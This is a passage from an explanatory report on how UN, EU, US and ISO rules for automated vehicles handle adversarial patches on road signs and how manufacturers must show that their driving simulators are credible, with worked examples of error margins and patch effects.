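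The companies decide when to stop testing by combining formal requirements, scenario coverage, mileage, certification results and engineering experience. Time and money also affect the decision. Participants had no established method for judging whether they had tested enough scenarios, and no generally effective way to define "safe enough". One warned that scenarios found by optimisation can stop representing real driving. That objection is fair when estimating average safety, but it would also exclude every computed adversarial patch from testing.

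None of the 13 challenges that Song and colleagues identified from the interviews concerns an attacker. They asked an open question about the main challenges, so attacks were probably not among the first things the participants thought of. This doesn't show that the companies ignore attacks, because none of the nine main questions mentioned them and a separate security team may handle such tests. Even if the nine participants had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to 28% of engineers naming attacks as a main challenge.

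The survey of 271 practitioners described earlier covers attacks directly, but not cars in particular. It found that researchers often overstate attackers' access, which may be one reason for firms to discount published attacks. Neither study measures how many vehicle makers test their systems with adversarial inputs.

### The United Nations rules

*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) reports that the UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted a framework for automated driving on 24 June 2026. Countries can use one of its two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, as a basis for their own rules. The other, the draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that have agreed to recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

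The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

Both texts require several kinds of evidence. Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system that, according to UN News, covers the driving system's full life cycle. They must also test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and report on safety after launch. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* also describes a required safety case, in which the manufacturer sets out claims, arguments and evidence to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk.

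Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, contrasts the draft's approach with one based on explicit performance figures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group similarly explained in March that the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

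Rules of this type are unlikely to name a patch that every car must withstand. Whether a manufacturer tests adversarial inputs depends on whether its own analysis identifies them as a risk and whether the auditors ask about them. The advantage is that developers would have no fixed list of patches to tune their systems to, as they can tune a defence to a standard set of digital attacks. The disadvantage is that two manufacturers could win approval with very different evidence about adversarial inputs, or with none.

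More detailed guidance could narrow the differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) describes draft guidance on suitable evidence that the UN working party was due to receive in September. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another proposal from June would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain.

The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI in vehicles through company processes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the aim is to avoid product-specific AI tests and the need for a new approval with each model update. This would let manufacturers correct faults quickly. But a retrained network can have new weaknesses, so the company's own process would have to require new attack tests after retraining.

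### National and European rules

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which contain no test against adversarial inputs. Regulators can investigate and seek recalls afterwards. At a UN meeting in January 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the American representative announced plans to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. The Chinese representative described a national regulation that builds on the same draft and adds more detailed provisions.

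*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets specific EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and for automated valet parking. At first, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit first for valet parking at up to 30 kilometres per hour.

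In the track-test scenarios listed in the regulation, the car has to obey different speed-limit signs, cope with roadworks marked by cones, and avoid obstacles that include a fallen traffic sign. To test for false alarms, the scenarios also include something harmless, such as a manhole lid, for which the car must not brake harder than 5 metres per second squared. None of the listed scenarios includes a sign or object that someone has altered to mislead the perception model.

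Some of the wording is broad enough to include attacks. The definition of operational safety covers missed detections and mentions foreseeable misuse by other road users. An approval authority might count a sign with an adversarial patch under this definition, although its examples of disturbances are fog, rain, shadows and sunlight. Manufacturers also need a separate cybersecurity approval and must report cybersecurity incidents and tampering every year.

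Similar rules apply to cars that still have a driver. The table of contents of the UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, published on EUR-Lex, lists an annex on the credibility of virtual tools. Another text on EUR-Lex brings these systems into EU approval for vehicles made in unlimited numbers.

### Industry standards and the AI Act

Manufacturers also use international standards to organise their work. The table lists four that bear on adversarial inputs.

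| Standard | Subject | Treatment of adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a technical fault, such as a camera misreading a sign in low sun | Excludes cybersecurity threats |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity of vehicle electronics | Covers the threats that the manufacturer's own analysis identifies |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | Developers choose test methods and limits to suit the component |
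| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design and validation of automated driving systems | Gives guidance on where cybersecurity affects safety |

None of them sets a particular adversarial test that every vehicle must pass. The security and safety teams can also each leave a patched stop sign to the other. The security team may see a perception problem, since nobody has broken into the car's electronics. The safety team may see a security threat that ISO 21448 excludes, because the sign was altered on purpose.

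Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names adversarial examples and requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. But it doesn't apply directly to vehicles, because Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older laws, including those on vehicle approval, from most of the Act's requirements.

The AI Act affects vehicle rules indirectly, through Article 109, which requires the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under the EU's general vehicle safety regulation. The 2022 rules on automated vehicles were made under that regulation, so a future version could include a duty to deal with adversarial inputs. The Commission's stated reasons for amending them in March 2026 don't mention the AI Act, but most of the Act was not due to apply until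 that August. Even a duty modelled on Article 15 of the Act would not specify which attacks to test or how many the car must withstand.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

The rules of the European Commission do say in detail how a manufacturer has to justify its simulator. The main steps are these:

1. Intended use. The manufacturer states what it will test, under which driving conditions, and how accurate the simulator has to be. It also considers how badly people could be hurt if the results were wrong.
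2. Records and staff. It stores every version of the simulator that it uses for certification, links each result to a version and trains the people involved.
3. Calibration. It adjusts values that nobody can measure directly until the simulator matches data from the real world, and documents the data and the procedure.
4. Internal checks. It looks for programming errors, estimates rounding errors and varies the inputs to find out which ones affect the results most.
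5. Comparison with real runs. It chooses measures, such as the detection rate or the moment when braking starts, and shows that the simulated and real values are close enough.
6. Uncertainty. It estimates how far errors in the inputs, the calibrated values and the design of the model could change the result, and adds safety margins.
7. Limits. The assessment ends with a defined range of uses for which the simulator is credible.

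The manufacturer collects all this in a simulation handbook. The approval authority reviews it and may run physical tests of its own.

To illustrate the sixth step, suppose a simulated car stops 2 metres before the line. The standard error in its stopping position is 0.5 metres from the brakes, 0.8 from the moment of detection and 0.6 from the choice of rendering software. If these errors are independent, the combined standard error is √(0.5² + 0.8² + 0.6²), or 1.1 metres. A manufacturer who wants a margin of two standard errors needs the simulated car to stop at least 2.2 metres before the line, so this result falls slightly short.

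The regulation doesn't say how close simulated and real results have to be in the fifth step. The manufacturer sets the tolerance and has to justify it for the purpose of the test. This is reasonable, since a parking system and a delivery van need different accuracy, but it gives the authority a lot to judge. However, the authority may not substitute its own judgement of the staff's expertise for the manufacturer's.

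### Ordinary scenes and adversarial ones

A manufacturer will normally compare the simulator with physical tests in ordinary scenes. The regulation expects the chosen scenarios to be good enough for the simulator to "perform in the same manner in scenarios outside of the validation scope". This is plausible for braking on a dry road, where a simulated stopping distance that is accurate at 30 and 50 kilometres per hour is probably accurate at 40 as well. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a sign with an adversarial patch, because it doesn't lie between two ordinary signs the way 40 lies between 30 and 50.

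In the simple model from the discussion of recorded images, an adversarial pattern shifted the weighted sum of the pixel values by 0.96. Suppose a shift of 0.7 is enough to change the output, and the simulator reproduces the pattern perfectly, but the real lens blurs fine detail and halves the pattern's contrast. The real shift is then only 0.48, so the attack works in simulation but fails on the road. If instead the simulator blurs the image and the real lens doesn't, the attack works on the road even though it failed in simulation.

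A comparison using ordinary signs could miss both errors. Apart from its edges and lettering, a stop sign is an even red surface, which looks the same with or without a slight blur. The detector might find the unaltered sign in 99% of frames in both settings, and the manufacturer would conclude that the simulator is accurate.

The search for influential inputs in the fourth step can go wrong for the same reason. If engineers vary the sharpness of the picture and the detector still finds every ordinary sign, they will reasonably treat sharpness as unimportant and calibrate it loosely. But when there is a patch in the scene, sharpness might determine whether the detector finds the sign. Safety margins don't help much either, because they allow for a car that stops a metre too late, not one that fails to stop because it never detects the sign.

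Still, much of the ordinary validation also applies to adversarial patches. The brakes and the rules for keeping or dropping a tracked object work the same way whether the car missed a sign because of fog or because of a patch. A manufacturer with a well-tested vehicle model could print patches, film them with the car's own camera over the whole approach and feed the measured detections into the simulator, much as Wang and colleagues did with a phone. It would need new physical evidence mainly for the camera and the detector.

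A simulator is credible only for its stated uses. Read strictly, the regulation therefore means that if a manufacturer claims robustness against patches on the basis of simulated tests, it must include patched signs among those uses and repeat the calibration and the comparison with printed patterns. Some of those patterns should come from a search in the simulator, because patterns found that way are the most likely to exploit its errors. But the credibility rules don't require manufacturers to claim robustness against patches.
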